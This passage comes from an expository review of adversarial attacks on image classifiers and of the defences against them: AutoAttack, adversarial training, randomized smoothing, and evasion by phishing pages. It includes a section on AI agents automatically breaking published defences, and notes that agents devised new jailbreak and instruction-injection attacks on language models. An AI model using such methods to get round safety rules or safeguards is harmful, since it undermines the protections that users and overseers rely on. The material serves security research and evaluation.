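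The two groups disagree about why people fail. Zhou and Firestone suggest that many of the smallest perturbations are invisible only because of the limits of eyesight and screens. They conjecture that visible attacks that transfer reliably will tend to produce images resembling the wrong class. Dujmović and colleagues reply that networks also fail on changes anyone can see, such as an altered colour or pose, and often rely on features that people see but ignore. The experiment with the 20 shared images counts against the conjecture, at least for that kind of image.

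Even strong agreement would be of limited use to a defender. In nearly all of these experiments, participants were given a short list of possible labels and an image that had already fooled a machine, but a defender has to work out which of countless inputs will fool the model. People's guesses could help when someone already suspects an image, for example when odd marks appear on a speed limit sign and only a few other numbers are possible.

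People might guess better with practice. In the experiment with television static, accuracy rose over the eight trials, with a correlation of 0.79 between trial number and accuracy. But participants may have improved partly by elimination, since the same eight images stayed on the screen and they could rule out those they had already matched.

### Perturbations that sway people slightly

Veerabadran, Goldman and colleagues (2023), in *Subtle adversarial image manipulations influence both human and machine perception*, used perturbations more like those in most attacks, spread thinly over ordinary photographs. In their first experiment, 38 people saw each picture briefly and chose between its true class and the attack's target class. The perturbations were large, changing brightness by up to 32 of 255 steps. People's error rate was an estimated 4 to 9 percentage points higher than with the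 same perturbation turned upside down. But a perturbation that large may have hidden parts of the object, so this result alone doesn't show that people perceived the target class.

Three larger experiments, each with almost 400 participants, removed the time limit and used perturbations of 2 to 16 steps. Each participant saw two altered copies of the same photograph and chose the one that looked more like a given class. In the most informative version of the task, one copy of an omelette photograph might be perturbed towards "cat" and the other towards "truck", and the question alternated between which looked more like a cat and which looked more like a truck. Someone who merely preferred the clearer picture would choose the same copy both times, so participants could produce the predicted pattern only by responding to the content of the perturbations.

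People leaned in the direction the attack intended. With changes of just 2 steps, they chose the predicted image on 52% of trials, while a network that the researchers hadn't used to make the perturbations chose it on 85.3%. The effect on people grew with the size of the perturbation, but even at 16 steps they rarely misidentified a single altered picture.

The results suggest that people and networks respond to some of the same subtle patterns in images, which fits the theory of non-robust features. But the effect is too small for a defender to use to detect attacks. One person would need to judge roughly 2,400 pairs of images to distinguish a 52% success rate from chance with the usual 95% confidence. Participants in the experiment also had pairs to compare and a question to answer, whereas someone checking uploads would see one picture at a time and would not know what to compare it with.

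### Reactive and proactive defence

If a defender can learn little from looking at the input, they have to reason about the attacker and the model. Biggio and Roli distinguish two ways of doing this. A reactive defender waits for an attack, analyses it and builds a countermeasure. The attacker then studies the countermeasure, and the cycle repeats.

Their example is image spam. Spam filters examined the text of an email, so around 2005 spammers began putting the advertisement in an attached picture. By 2006 and 2007 they were sending these emails in large volumes. Filter makers responded by storing signatures of known spam pictures and extracting text from suspicious ones. Spammers then added random noise to make the text harder for software to read, much like the distorted letters that websites use to block spammers' automated programs. Filter makers next trained classifiers on the pictures'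 visual features. Each countermeasure dealt with the spam already in circulation and gave spammers a new system to study. KataGo's developers similarly trained the program on one ring attack at a time.

Before releasing a system, a proactive defender identifies relevant threats, simulates the attacks, adds countermeasures where they seem necessary, and repeats the process. To simulate an attack, somebody must first think of it.

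A defender could have foreseen the general idea of image spam without computing a gradient. A spammer needs recipients to read an advertisement and can put almost anything in an email. People can still read the advertisement if it is sent as a picture, but the filter no longer has its text to examine. This is easier to see in hindsight, though. A filter maker in 2004 could have listed many other plausible tricks, such as links to web pages or text in unusual alphabets, and wouldn't have known which one spammers would adopt.

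### What attackers know

Attackers can gain from errors other than letting a harmful input through. Biggio and Roli also list attacks on availability, which disrupt a system for its legitimate users. For example, a company's rival might want a spam filter to block the company's genuine emails. A defender who tests only whether spam gets through would miss that attack, and a detector that rejects anything suspicious could make it easier.

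An attacker also looks for cues that the model uses and that are easy to change. In *Classifiers under Attack*, a 2017 talk on security classifiers, Evans says that evasion succeeds mainly because developers train on samples of past attacks, which often differ from harmless samples in superficial, easily altered ways. A classifier can score extremely well in testing by learning those differences. Dujmović and colleagues cite an extreme case in which researchers added a single pixel to CIFAR-10 photographs to indicate each image's class. Networks trained on these images learned to classify them by that pixel alone.

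A person reviewing the same photographs would look at the animals and vehicles and might never think of the pixel. To find such cues, a defender can ask what an attacker would lose by changing each feature. An attacker loses nothing by adding text strings to the end of a program, as the Cylance case showed. But ransomware has to encrypt the victim's files, though its author may be able to disguise how it does so. A detector that depends mainly on the strings is therefore easier to evade than one that depends on the encryption, even if both are equally accurate on a test set.

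An experienced attacker also understands how a defence changes the search for errors. Goodfellow and Papernot illustrate this with a model that first returns probabilities and then, as a defence, only its top label. The attacker loses the gradient, but the model still misclassifies every image it misclassified before, so the attacker can use a surrogate model to find the same errors.

Goodfellow and Papernot compare most defences to whack-a-mole, because closing one hole leaves others open. So when an attack stops working, a defender needs to find out whether the model's errors are gone or just harder to find with that method. This takes technical understanding, which people have mostly gained by breaking systems themselves.

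### Is "think like an attacker" good advice?

Adam Shostack, who worked on threat modelling at Microsoft and wrote the textbook *Threat Modeling* (2014), argues that telling engineers to think like attackers doesn't help them. He compares it to telling someone to think like a professional chef. A home cook doesn't know how a chef plans a menu or runs a kitchen, and can't learn this just by trying to imagine it. Engineers who have never attacked a system will picture an attacker like themselves, and may be overconfident in the result.

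Shostack instead recommends a procedure built around four questions: what are we building, what can go wrong, what should we do about it, and did we do a good job? Engineers first draw a diagram of the system and mark where data from outsiders enters. They then check the diagram against a list of general types of threat, such as impersonation or data tampering.

For a malware detector like Cylance's, the diagram would show a file arriving, a program extracting its features, a model computing a score, and a list of exceptions that can change the verdict. An engineer with no experience of attacks could ask who controls the contents of the file, and whether an outsider could make a file resemble something on the list. These questions come close to identifying the weakness that Skylight's researchers exploited, but it took an experiment to find that strings from a particular game raise the score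 to 999.

The failures of published defences partly support Shostack. Their designers tried to think like attackers but lacked the experience to choose the right attack. But knowing the general categories of threat wouldn't have helped them choose the right loss function either. Structured threat modelling is probably more useful for deciding what to test than for judging whether a test was strong enough.

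### From intuition to checklists

Researchers have written down much of what experienced attackers know. *On Evaluating Adversarial Robustness* (2019), by nine authors including Nicholas Carlini, Aleksander Mądry and designers of the Boundary Attack, gives advice on testing defences and condenses it into a checklist. Under the checklist, the tester states a precise threat model, attacks the defence with full knowledge of how it works, and publishes the code so that others can attack it too. The checklist also includes sanity checks that can expose gradient masking.

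Some items cover what to try when an attack fails, such as running it for longer to see whether it has converged, attacking without gradients, transferring examples from a similar undefended model, and averaging over any randomness in the defence. A newcomer who works through them will avoid many of the mistakes described in the previous section.

A checklist works less well when an item calls for judgement. A designer can follow the sound advice to "use an adaptive attack" and still choose the wrong attack. Diagnostic measurements also need interpretation. *Geometry Is Not Robustness* (Durgule, 2026), a small study by an independent researcher, recorded each step of PGD attacks on clothing-image classifiers with different levels of robustness. Adversarially trained models with substantially different accuracy under attack had similar loss curves and similarly steady gradient directions,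 so a tester could not have told how robust a model was from a smooth loss curve alone. The number of steps before a model made an error distinguished these models better.

### AutoAttack and its successors

Croce and Hein turned part of this expertise into a program in 2020. Their AutoAttack runs four attacks in sequence and counts an image as correctly classified only if it survives all of them:

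- **Auto-PGD with cross-entropy**, which adjusts its own step size.
- **Auto-PGD with a loss that ignores the scale of the scores.** It divides the lead of the correct class by the gap between the highest and third-highest scores.
- **FAB**, a minimum-norm attack that looks for the closest point across the decision boundary.
- **Square Attack**, which uses no gradients. It changes random square patches of the image and keeps the changes that help.

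The scale-free loss deals with the problem that made defensive distillation look effective. Suppose a picture shows a cat, and the scores for "cat", "dog" and "truck" are 8, 5 and 3. The ratio is (8 − 5)/(8 − 3), or 0.6. If a defence multiplies every score by 100, the ratio is still 0.6, so the attack has the same information as before. Square Attack tests defences that make gradients useless in other ways.

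AutoAttack has no settings for testers to choose, so they can't weaken the attack by choosing badly. Croce and Hein ran it on more than 50 published models. In all but one case, accuracy under attack was lower than the original paper had reported, often by more than ten percentage points. AutoAttack has since become the standard test for comparing image classifiers, and RobustBench, a public ranking of robust models, uses it.

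AutoAttack can still fail without giving any sign of it. As Scionis, Melis and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Frontiers*, point out, a high score may mean that the model is strong or that all four attacks are weak against it, and AutoAttack has no way of telling these apart. They build on AttackBench, in which Cinà and colleagues compared each attack with the best result that any attack in a large collection achieved on each image. The comparison uses the curve of accuracy against perturbation size. A stronger attack leaves a smaller area under this curve, and its optimality index is

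(area with no attack − area left by this attack) / (area with no attack − area left by the whole collection).

Suppose a model is 90% accurate on clean images, and the whole collection of attacks reduces its accuracy to zero at a perturbation size of 1. With no attack, the area under the accuracy curve up to that size is 0.9. If one attack reduces the area by 0.54, to 0.36, and the collection reduces it by 0.60, to 0.30, the attack's index is 0.54/0.60, or 0.9, so it achieves 90% of the collection's reduction.

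Scionis and colleagues used the index to build new combinations of attacks. Their algorithm repeatedly gives more computation to whichever attack would raise the average index most for the computation it uses. They tested the combinations on 13 defences that they hadn't used to build them. For L2 perturbations, a combination limited to 4,000 runs of the model or its gradient matched or beat AutoAttack on 12 of the 13, while AutoAttack used up to 7,566. For L-infinity perturbations, their best result was 10 of 13. They also found that rankings of defences depend heavily on the perturbation size. When they changed it from the size that RobustBench uses, 17 defences on CIFAR-10 moved by at least five places in the L2 ranking.

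The index helps testers notice when an attack is weak, which AutoAttack does not. But it measures attacks only against others in the collection, so if a new defence defeats all of them for the same reason, the best of them will still score 1. Recognising that all the attacks share a flaw still takes someone who understands the defence.

### Can AI agents do the attacker's work?

Tramèr and colleagues concluded in 2020 that nobody could automate adaptive attacks, because each defence needed its own attack. At the time, automation meant running a fixed program. An AI agent, a language model that can write and run code and revise its work, might read a defence's code and design an attack for it.

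Carlini, Rando and colleagues (2025), in *AutoAdvExBench*, tested this on 51 implementations of published defences for image classifiers, mostly using the code as researchers had released it. They added 24 defences from a self-study course, where the code had been rewritten to be short and easy to analyse. The agent received the code, a perturbation budget and 1,000 images, and had to return altered images. An attack succeeded if it cut the defence's accuracy to less than half of what it was on the unaltered images. A program can check this, so the test needed no human judge.

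General-purpose coding agents broke none of the defences. Carlini and colleagues then built a specialized agent that worked through the problem in the order an expert would. It first got the defended model running, then made it possible to compute gradients, tried a single gradient-sign step and finally extended this to an attack with many steps. With Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best model on the published code, the agent got this far:

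| Stage | Defences that reached it, out of 51 |
|---|---|
| Ran the defended model correctly | 31 |
| Computed gradients through it | 22 |
| Made a single-step attack work | 13 |
| Broke the defence with many steps | 11 |

Half of the 40 failures came at the start, when the agent couldn't get the defence running in the required form. The models broke none of the 16 defences written for the first version of TensorFlow, a machine learning library, because they kept calling functions that version didn't have. We can learn little from these failures about attackers' intuition.

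The other half are more relevant. In nine cases the agent ran the model but couldn't compute gradients, almost always because the defence included a step with no obvious gradient. In nine more it computed gradients, but they didn't help the attack. For one defence, it replaced the difficult step's gradient with the gradient of the sum of the image's pixels, which let the code run but had nothing to do with the classification. When the many-step attack failed because of bad gradients, the agent never worked out how to fix them. An expert would recognize gradient masking here and look for an approximation, as Athalye and colleagues did in 2018.

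The course exercises were much easier than the published defences. An agent using the older Claude 3.5 Sonnet broke 18 of the 24 exercises but only 6 or 9 of the 51 published defences (the paper gives both figures). Claude 3.7 Sonnet broke only 13 of the exercises. Giving an agent the paper that described the defence didn't help, and sometimes made the results worse. Even the text of a published attack on the same defence made no significant difference. The agents could not yet turn an expert's written idea into a working attack on unfamiliar code.

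These models date from 2024 and early 2025, and coding agents have improved greatly since, so the success rates probably far understate what current agents can do. *Evaluating Frontier AI Agents as Autonomous Clinical Security Auditors* (Eniolade, 2026) tested newer models on related tasks. Agents received written instructions for four security tests of medical prediction models, including a gradient-sign attack and a simplified Boundary Attack, and had to write the code themselves. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and GPT-4.1 completed all 18 of their runs correctly, while the older GPT-4o completed 11. This was a pilot by a single researcher, and the instructions specified which attacks to use, so it measured how well the agents could carry out an expert's plan.

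*Claudini* (2026) comes closer to testing whether agents can invent attacks, because its agents devised new language-model attacks that outperformed more than 30 existing methods on benchmarks for breaking safety rules and injecting instructions. The agents could improve an attack by repeatedly changing it and measuring the result. This approach suits any problem with a clear score, including breaking an image defence with a stated perturbation budget, so there is little reason to think agents will be unable to find the right loss or approximation for much longer.

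Choosing the problem is harder to automate in this way. In the image benchmark, people decided in advance that an attacker could change each pixel by a fixed amount, and the automatic check rejected anything else. An agent following those rules could find the worst perturbation for every image without having any reason to consider a sticker, a rotated object or an unaltered photograph that the model gets wrong. Similarly, someone had to notice that spammers could send pictures before anyone could measure how well a filter handled them.

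## Can a defence hold against attacks that nobody foresaw?

A defender who can't list every attack can define a set of inputs, such as all images within a certain distance of the original, and try to make the model classify every one correctly. If that works, it doesn't matter how an attacker searches the set. In adversarial training, the defender trains the model on the worst inputs that a search of the set can find. In certification, the defender proves that the model classifies every input in the set correctly. Neither method guarantees anything about inputs outside the set.

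### Training on the worst case

Ordinary training looks for weights θ that minimize the average loss on the training images. Mądry and colleagues replaced the loss on each image with the highest loss that an attacker could cause:

minimize over θ the average of [ max over δ in S of L(θ, x + δ, y) ].

Here x is an image, y is its label and S is the set of permitted perturbations. The maximum inside the brackets is the attacker's problem, and the minimization outside is the defender's. The training loop alternates between them:

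1. Take a batch of labelled images.
2. Run PGD against the current weights to find a damaging perturbation for each image.
3. Compute the loss on the altered images with their original labels, and adjust the weights to reduce it.
4. Move to the next batch and compute new perturbations, because the weights have changed.

The third step treats each perturbation as fixed, although the worst perturbation depends on the weights. Mądry and colleagues justify this with Danskin's theorem. If a perturbation is the single worst one, the gradient of the loss at that perturbation is also the gradient of the worst-case loss, so a small step that lowers the loss at that perturbation also lowers the worst-case loss. PGD only approximates the worst perturbation, and networks with ReLUs don't quite meet the theorem's smoothness conditions, so the theorem supports the method but doesn't guarantee that it works.

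Unlike KataGo's training on past attacks, adversarial training runs a new attack on every batch, so the network can't succeed by memorizing a fixed list of perturbations.

An early version of adversarial training, by Goodfellow and colleagues, gave equal weight to the loss on clean digits and the loss on digits altered by one gradient-sign step. In their comparison with random noise, this training cut a maxout network's error rate on altered digits from 89.4% to 17.9%. When the trained network misclassified an altered digit, its average confidence was still 81.4%. The true error rate was probably higher than 17.9%, because the test used the same one-step attack as the training.

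### Progress on the public ranking

RobustBench tests models with AutoAttack and accepts only certain kinds of model, because a standard attack can't reliably test every design. Its best-known ranking uses CIFAR-10 and allows each pixel value to change by up to 8 of the 255 brightness steps. The table also includes a later result from *Adversarial Robustness Limits via Scaling-Law and Human-Alignment Studies* (Bartoldson, Diffenderfer and colleagues, 2024), which used the same attack and the same limit on pixel changes.

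| Network | Clean accuracy | Robust accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 94.78% | 0.00% |
| Mądry and colleagues | 87.14% | 44.04% |
| Top of the ranking in late 2020 | 91.10% | 65.87% |
| Bartoldson and colleagues, 2024 | 93.68% | 73.71% |

The 2017 network from Mądry and colleagues had kept 45.8% accuracy in its designers' twenty-step test, so the stronger attack lowered its accuracy by less than two percentage points. Most defences that relied on masked gradients lost far more. Four of the published defences in the 2020 ranking had less than 2% robust accuracy. Yu and colleagues wrote in 2026 that adversarial training is still one of the most effective defences.

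Much of the later progress came from more training data. In the 2020 ranking, a network trained with extra images reached 65.87%, while one with the same architecture reached 57.14% without them. CIFAR-10 has only 50,000 training images, so Bartoldson and colleagues used image generators to produce 300 million more. They also ran a ten-step attack on every training image, which makes each training step take about nine times as much computation as an ordinary one.

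Even so, the 2024 network fails on more than a quarter of the test images under attack.

### Certificates from random noise

AutoAttack can only show that four attacks failed. Randomized smoothing gives a mathematical guarantee that covers every attack within a stated L2 distance. Cohen, Rosenfeld and Kolter (2019), in *Certified Adversarial Robustness via Randomized Smoothing*, proved the tightest possible guarantee for the version with Gaussian noise. It turns a network that classifies noisy images well into a new classifier that decides by vote:

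1. Make many copies of the input and add independent Gaussian noise with standard deviation σ to each.
2. Run the network on every copy and return the class with the most votes.
3. From the vote count, calculate a value p such that, with high confidence, at least a share p of all possible noisy copies would receive that class.
4. If p is above one half, certify that the answer stays the same for every input within an L2 distance of R = σ·Φ⁻¹(p).

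Suppose σ is 0.5 and p is 0.9. The point on the bell curve with 90% of the probability below it is 1.28, so R = 0.5 × 1.28 = 0.64.

To see where the formula comes from, imagine that an attacker moves the image by a distance r. The cloud of noisy copies moves with it, but still overlaps the old cloud. The attacker gains the most votes if the errors lie behind a flat boundary at right angles to the move. Even then, the winning class's share falls only to

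Φ(Φ⁻¹(p) − r/σ).

In the example, a move of 0.3 lowers the share from 90% to 75%, and a move of 0.64 lowers it to 50%, where another class could first win. Any other arrangement of the errors takes fewer votes from the winning class, so the guarantee doesn't depend on the true shape of the boundary.

The radius matches Ford and colleagues' flat-boundary estimate of the distance to the nearest error, but here the radius is guaranteed. The underlying network may still misclassify inputs in a small region right beside the image, but too few of the noisy copies fall in that region to change the vote.

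The number of copies limits the radius. If a thousand copies all receive the same class, p is about 0.997 at 95% confidence, which gives a radius of 1.37 when σ is 0.5. If 100,000 copies all receive the same class, the radius is still only about 2.0, and the network has to run 100,000 times to certify one answer.

More noise increases the radius only if the network can still recognize the picture. For instance, if the right class gets 99% of the votes at σ = 0.25, the radius is 0.58. If its share drops to 70% at σ = 1, the radius shrinks to 0.52.

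On ImageNet, Cohen and colleagues certified correct answers for 49% of images at a radius of 0.5, and at the time no other certified defence had proved feasible on that dataset. But the radius is small. If the change is spread evenly over the 150,528 values of a 224-by-224 colour image, each value can change by only about a third of one brightness step. Changing every value by 8 steps moves the image an L2 distance of 12.2. Certifying that distance with a thousand unanimous votes would require a σ of about 4.4, more than four times the full brightness range, and no network could recognize a picture under that much noise.

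*An Overview and Prospective Outlook on Robust Training and Certification* (2022) notes that ordinary Gaussian smoothing certifies only a ball in L2 distance, so researchers have developed other kinds of noise to cover regions of other shapes. The defender still has to choose the shape in advance.

A certificate also guarantees only that an answer is stable, not that it is correct. *Provably Robust Adversarial Examples* (2020) uses the certification procedure to measure the strength of an attack on a smoothed classifier by the radius within which the classifier provably keeps giving the wrong class. An attacker who changes the original image enough could get a certificate for the wrong answer.

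### Exact verification

For some networks, a defender can check a whole set of inputs without sampling. When a verifier assumes which units of a ReLU network are on and which are off (outputting zero), the network becomes a linear function, and standard optimization can find its worst output for that case. If no case contains a wrong answer, the network is robust on the whole set.

The amount of computation verification needs depends on how many units could be either on or off. Suppose a unit in the first layer receives a total of 0.8 for the original image, and the absolute values of its weights add up to 5. If every input can change by up to 0.1, the total stays between 0.3 and 1.3, so the unit is always on. If every input can change by up to 0.2, the total can be anywhere from −0.2 to 1.8, so the verifier has to check both cases.

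Each undecided unit can double the number of cases. Twenty such units give about a million combinations, and 100 give about 10³⁰. Good verifiers can discard many combinations at once, but the general problem is NP-complete, so no known algorithm avoids exponential growth in the worst case. Larger networks and larger perturbation budgets leave more units undecided.

Faster methods calculate a range for each unit and pass these ranges through the network. The ranges include every value the units can take, but they can be wider than necessary. For example, if x lies between 0 and 1, then x − x is always 0, but a method that treats the two copies of x separately gives a range of −1 to 1. Errors like this build up over many layers, so the method may fail to certify a network that is robust.

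Even with unlimited computing power, a defender would still have to specify the set of inputs that the defence must cover. A mathematical formula can describe all images within a given distance of a photograph, but nobody knows how to write one for all images that people would recognize as a stop sign.

### Attacks outside the written set

Everyday changes to an image can easily exceed the per-pixel limit that defines an L-infinity set. Moving a black-and-white edge by one pixel changes some values by the full brightness range, about 32 times the limit used for CIFAR-10, even though the picture looks almost the same.

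Kang, Sun and colleagues (2019), in *Testing Robustness Against Unforeseen Adversaries*, measured how well adversarial training protects a model against attacks it wasn't trained on. They trained 48 networks on 100 ImageNet classes, then tested them with several kinds of attack. The unforeseen ones included warping the image, optimizing the brightness of artificial snowflakes and altering the image's compressed JPEG representation.

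Their score compares a network's accuracy under an attack with the best accuracy they could get by training against that same attack. A score of 100 means that the network did as well as if its designer had foreseen the attack. Ordinary training scored an average of 14.0 over six unforeseen attacks, and the best network trained only on L2 perturbations scored 50.7. Training on L2 perturbations thus helped a lot, but gave only about half the protection of knowing each attack in advance.

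Training harder on one kind of perturbation could make the network weaker against others, and a defender who tested only the first kind would miss this. When Kang and colleagues raised the L-infinity training budget from 8 to 32 brightness steps, the score against L-infinity attacks rose from 82.6 to 88.1, but the average score against unforeseen attacks fell from 42.2 to 31.8.

Adding a second known attack to the training barely helped. At each training step, the researchers computed an L-infinity and an L2 perturbation and trained on whichever caused the higher loss. This doubled the computation but raised the best average score only from 50.7 to 50.9.

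A later version of the paper, by Kaufmann, Kang and colleagues (2019), expanded the test to eight main attacks on all 1,000 ImageNet classes. One overlays a pattern like wood grain and another adds coloured polygons, as in a kaleidoscope. The attacker has full access to the network and optimizes the settings of each pattern with PGD. The researchers also ran a human study to check that the altered pictures kept their meaning. The table shows the accuracy of three versions of ResNet-50.

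| Training | Clean images | L-infinity attack, 4 steps | Average of eight unforeseen attacks | JPEG attack | Wood grain | Kaleidoscope |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 76.1% | 0.0% | 1.6% | 0.0% | 6.3% | 0.0% |
| Against L-infinity, up to 8 steps | 54.5% | 38.9% | 10.0% | 6.9% | 23.9% | 0.7% |
| Against L2, up to a length of 5 | 56.1% | 34.1% | 13.9% | 39.7% | 19.4% | 0.3% |

Adversarial training helped against most of the new attacks, but average accuracy remained low, and the kaleidoscope attack defeated all three networks almost completely. The network trained on L2 perturbations did far better against the JPEG attack than the one trained on L-infinity perturbations, so the choice of training perturbations can matter a lot even when the defender doesn't know which attack will come.

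A network could do better on this test without L-infinity robustness. ConvNeXt-V2-large, a newer network with more training data and no adversarial training, averaged 19.2% accuracy on the unforeseen attacks, although the L-infinity attack reduced its accuracy to 0.0%. General improvements in image recognition therefore seem to help too, but 19.2% is still poor for a network that classifies 87.3% of clean images correctly.

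These tests measure performance on a hidden list of attacks, which is the closest researchers can get to testing attacks that nobody has thought of. Once they publish the list, defenders can train on it, and a good score no longer shows that a defence works against attacks its designers did not foresee.

### The cost in ordinary accuracy

The ImageNet results also show that training for robustness can reduce accuracy on clean images. ResNet-50 lost 21.6 percentage points of clean accuracy when trained against L-infinity attacks. Kaufmann and colleagues found that raising the perturbation budget in L2 training from 1 to 5 lowered clean accuracy from 69.1% to 56.1% but increased average accuracy on the unforeseen attacks from 6.4% to 13.9%.

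A linear model shows one reason for the trade-off. Goodfellow and colleagues worked out that adversarial training of logistic regression is equivalent to ordinary training on the score

(score for the correct class) − ε · (sum of the absolute weights).

In the earlier example with 100 inputs, this gives a score of 2 − 0.05 × 50 = −0.5 after the attack. Now suppose one input is only weakly related to the class and adds an average of 0.02 to the correct score per unit of weight. An attacker can subtract 0.05 per unit, so any weight on that input lowers the worst-case score by 0.03 per unit. Training on the worst case therefore pushes the weight towards zero, although the input would have helped on ordinary data. Ilyas and colleagues call this kind of input a non-robust feature, and many such features together may account for a lot of a model's accuracy.

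The trade-off varies. On MNIST, adversarial training helped Goodfellow and colleagues reduce the error rate on clean digits from 0.94% to 0.84%. On CIFAR-10, the 2024 network has almost the same clean accuracy as the ordinary network in the ranking, although the best ordinary networks now get close to 100%.

Whether a defence justifies the loss of clean accuracy depends partly on how often attacks occur. If every mistake is equally harmful and every attack stays within the tested budget, the L-infinity version of ResNet-50 makes fewer mistakes than the ordinary one only when more than 36% of inputs are attacks. The 2024 CIFAR-10 network makes fewer mistakes than the ranking's ordinary network once attacks make up about 1.5% of inputs, or about 8% when compared with an ordinary network that has perfect clean accuracy. A malware detector might justify a larger loss of accuracy, because one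 successful attack can do more harm than many false alarms.

### Would more data and computing power be enough?

Bartoldson and colleagues tried to predict how far adversarial training could go if researchers kept enlarging it. They trained networks with 6 million to 316 million parameters on 5 million to 100 million artificial images, and fitted formulas to the results. For training images of perfect quality, one formula was

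loss = A/Nᵅ + B/Dᵝ + E,

where N is the number of parameters, D is the number of training images, and the other constants come from the fit. The first two terms shrink as the network and dataset grow. E is the loss that remains however large they become.

The formula implies that robust accuracy on CIFAR-10 levels off at about 90%. Training a network to that level would take about 10³⁰ arithmetic operations, or roughly 3,000 years on 25,000 leading graphics processors. The network with 73.71% robust accuracy took a little over 10²¹ operations, so the prediction extrapolates about a billionfold. It also assumes that network designs and training methods stay similar. Still, three ways of fitting the results led to similar conclusions, and they make scaling up alone look hopeless.

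The researchers then checked whether 100% accuracy was a sensible target. Three members of the team looked at the 2,629 altered test images that the best network had misclassified, and on average they classified only about 64% correctly. If people could correctly classify all the images that the network got right, their overall accuracy would be 90.46%, close to the predicted limit.

Some of the attacks had changed what the pictures showed. One horse no longer looked like a horse to the people who saw it. Using answers from these people and GPT-4, Bartoldson and colleagues judged 727 of the images to be invalid because their original labels no longer fitted. In 39% of these, most of the people made the same mistake as the network. On tiny CIFAR-10 images, a strong attack on a robust network can draw part of another object within the budget, which is supposed to be small enough to preserve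 the label.

Removing the invalid images raised the network's robust accuracy to 79.49% and the estimate for people to 96.46%. So bad labels explain part of the network's shortfall from a perfect score, but hardly any of its gap with people. These numbers are rough because there were only three participants, all from the research team.

A different kind of network might help if scale isn't enough. In *Neither Adversarial Training Nor Purification*, Habibi, Ziu and colleagues (2026) built one from units that behave like coupled oscillators, each pulling its neighbours towards the same state. Without adversarial training, it reached 76.63% accuracy on CIFAR-10 under a version of AutoAttack designed for randomised models, and 86.81% on clean images.

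That is probably not a better result than the 73.71% from 2024, even though the number is higher. Adversarial examples transferred from an ordinary ResNet-50 reduced the new network's accuracy to 70.59%. An attacker with full access could use those examples too, so the network's true robust accuracy can't be higher than that. A transfer attack beating a white-box attack is also a warning sign of masked gradients, although another attack that uses no gradients did worse than the white-box attack, as expected when gradients aren't masked.

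The result also depended on the design. When Habibi and colleagues changed each oscillator from two dimensions to four, clean accuracy rose to 92.06% but robust accuracy fell to 0.03%. They acknowledge that stronger attacks designed for the original network may lower its robust accuracy further. If a substantial part of that accuracy remains, the approach would still be valuable because it needs much less computation than adversarial training.

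### Limits and checks around the model

A company can also make attacks harder without changing the model, for example by limiting how many inputs a customer can submit. The label-only attack by Ilyas, Engstrom and colleagues needed a median of 2.7 million queries, which would take more than seven years from one account with a limit of 1,000 images a day. But HopSkipJump could cause an error with a barely visible change after only 1,000 queries, so the same limit would allow one such attack every day. An attacker with 20 accounts could also run the 20,000-query version in a day.

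The company can also store a compact fingerprint of each image to detect customers who keep sending nearly identical ones. The attacker can respond by spreading the queries over several accounts or by taking larger steps. Larger steps make the gradient estimates less accurate, so the attack needs more queries. Honest customers can be flagged too, for example when they send consecutive frames of a video.

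Neither measure gives much protection against transfer attacks like those of Zhang and colleagues, in which the attacker may send the target only one altered image.

A second check can help if it fails on different inputs than the model does. Suppose an attack fools the model 10% of the time. An independent check with the same failure rate would reduce the attacker's success rate to 1%, but a check that fails on 40% of the attacks that fool the model would reduce it only to 4%.

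A second neural network is rarely independent in this sense. In the MNIST experiments by Goodfellow and colleagues, examples made for an ordinary network fooled an adversarially trained one 19.6% of the time, and examples made for the adversarially trained network fooled the ordinary one 40.9% of the time. Each of those attacks targeted only one network, but an attacker who knew about both could optimize against them together, much as Carlini and Wagner did when they merged a classifier with its detector.

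A better check uses information that the attacker can't change through the same input. For example, a car can compare its reading of a road sign with a map of known stop signs. The attacker would then have to alter the map as well as the sign. The car would still need a rule for signs that aren't on the map yet.

Zhang and colleagues give an example of such a check working and then failing. They considered a picture of a headline about a billionaire's death, altered so that a model would perceive a photograph of a famous billionaire instead. When asked who had died, Grok rejected the story because it found no other reports to support it. The attacker could avoid this check by asking only who was in the picture. Grok would then name the billionaire, which is correct for the photograph it perceives, and people who saw the headline next to that answer would conclude that he had died.

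## What do attackers outside the laboratory do?

Researchers carried out nearly all of the attacks described so far. At a seminar on the security of machine learning in July 2022, attendees from industry kept telling the academics that "real attackers guess". A survey presented there had found that practitioners saw little reason to secure their models. In *Real Attackers Don't Compute Gradients*, Apruzzese, Anderson and colleagues (2023) investigated whether criminals use the methods that researchers study. They searched the AI Incident Database, a public collection of reported failures, and found no incident involving adversarial examples or gradient calculations.

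A database of this kind contains only what somebody noticed and reported, so they also asked a well-known security company for data from a phishing detector it was running for its customers.

### Phishing pages that confused a commercial detector

A phishing page imitates a company's website to steal passwords or card details. In *Do Users fall for Real Adversarial Phishing?*, Draganovic, Dambra and colleagues (2023) describe a detector at a company they call Sigma that uses deep learning to judge pages by their appearance. It compares each page with the websites of known brands, such as PayPal, and computes its confidence that the page is imitating one of them. It treats the page as phishing if the confidence is high, treats it as harmless if the confidence is low, and otherwise puts it in a queue for human analysts.

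According to Vassilev and colleagues, the detector that Apruzzese's group studied had marked 4,600 pages as uncertain, and the group identified 100 adversarial examples among them. The group's own presentation gives about 9,000 uncertain pages for July 2022 alone. Whichever total is right, the 100 examples don't show how common evasion is, because most of the uncertain pages looked different from anything in the training data and the researchers examined only a small subset of the rest.

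Two researchers then tried to infer how each of the 100 pages had confused the detector. *Are Adversarial Phishing Webpages a Threat in Reality?* (Yuan, Hao and colleagues, 2024) reprints their counts.

| Inferred change | Pages out of 100 |
|---|---|
| Company name in a different style | 25 |
| Blurry logo | 23 |
| Cropping | 20 |
| No company name | 16 |
| No visual logo | 13 |
| Different logo | 12 |
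| Stretched logo | 11 |
| Multiple forms or images | 10 |
| Background patterns | 8 |
| Obscured "log in" text | 6 |
| Masking | 3 |

The counts add up to 147, so some pages combined several changes. Anyone with an image editor could make these changes, and phishers have known them for decades. Vassilev and colleagues conclude that these attackers didn't use optimization.

Yuan and colleagues inferred the changes from the finished pages, though, so they couldn't confirm what the people who made the pages intended. A blurry logo may be a deliberate trick or the result of careless copying. The researchers also had no access to the detector, so they couldn't test which change had caused it to fail.

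### What evasion costs the phisher

A phishing page has to deceive a person as well as the detector, and a badly distorted logo might give it away. Yuan and colleagues tested this by having 470 people judge 15 screenshots each. Half saw genuine pages and ordinary phishing pages. The other half saw genuine pages, some of the 100 evasive pages, and phishing pages that the researchers had altered to get past their own detector.

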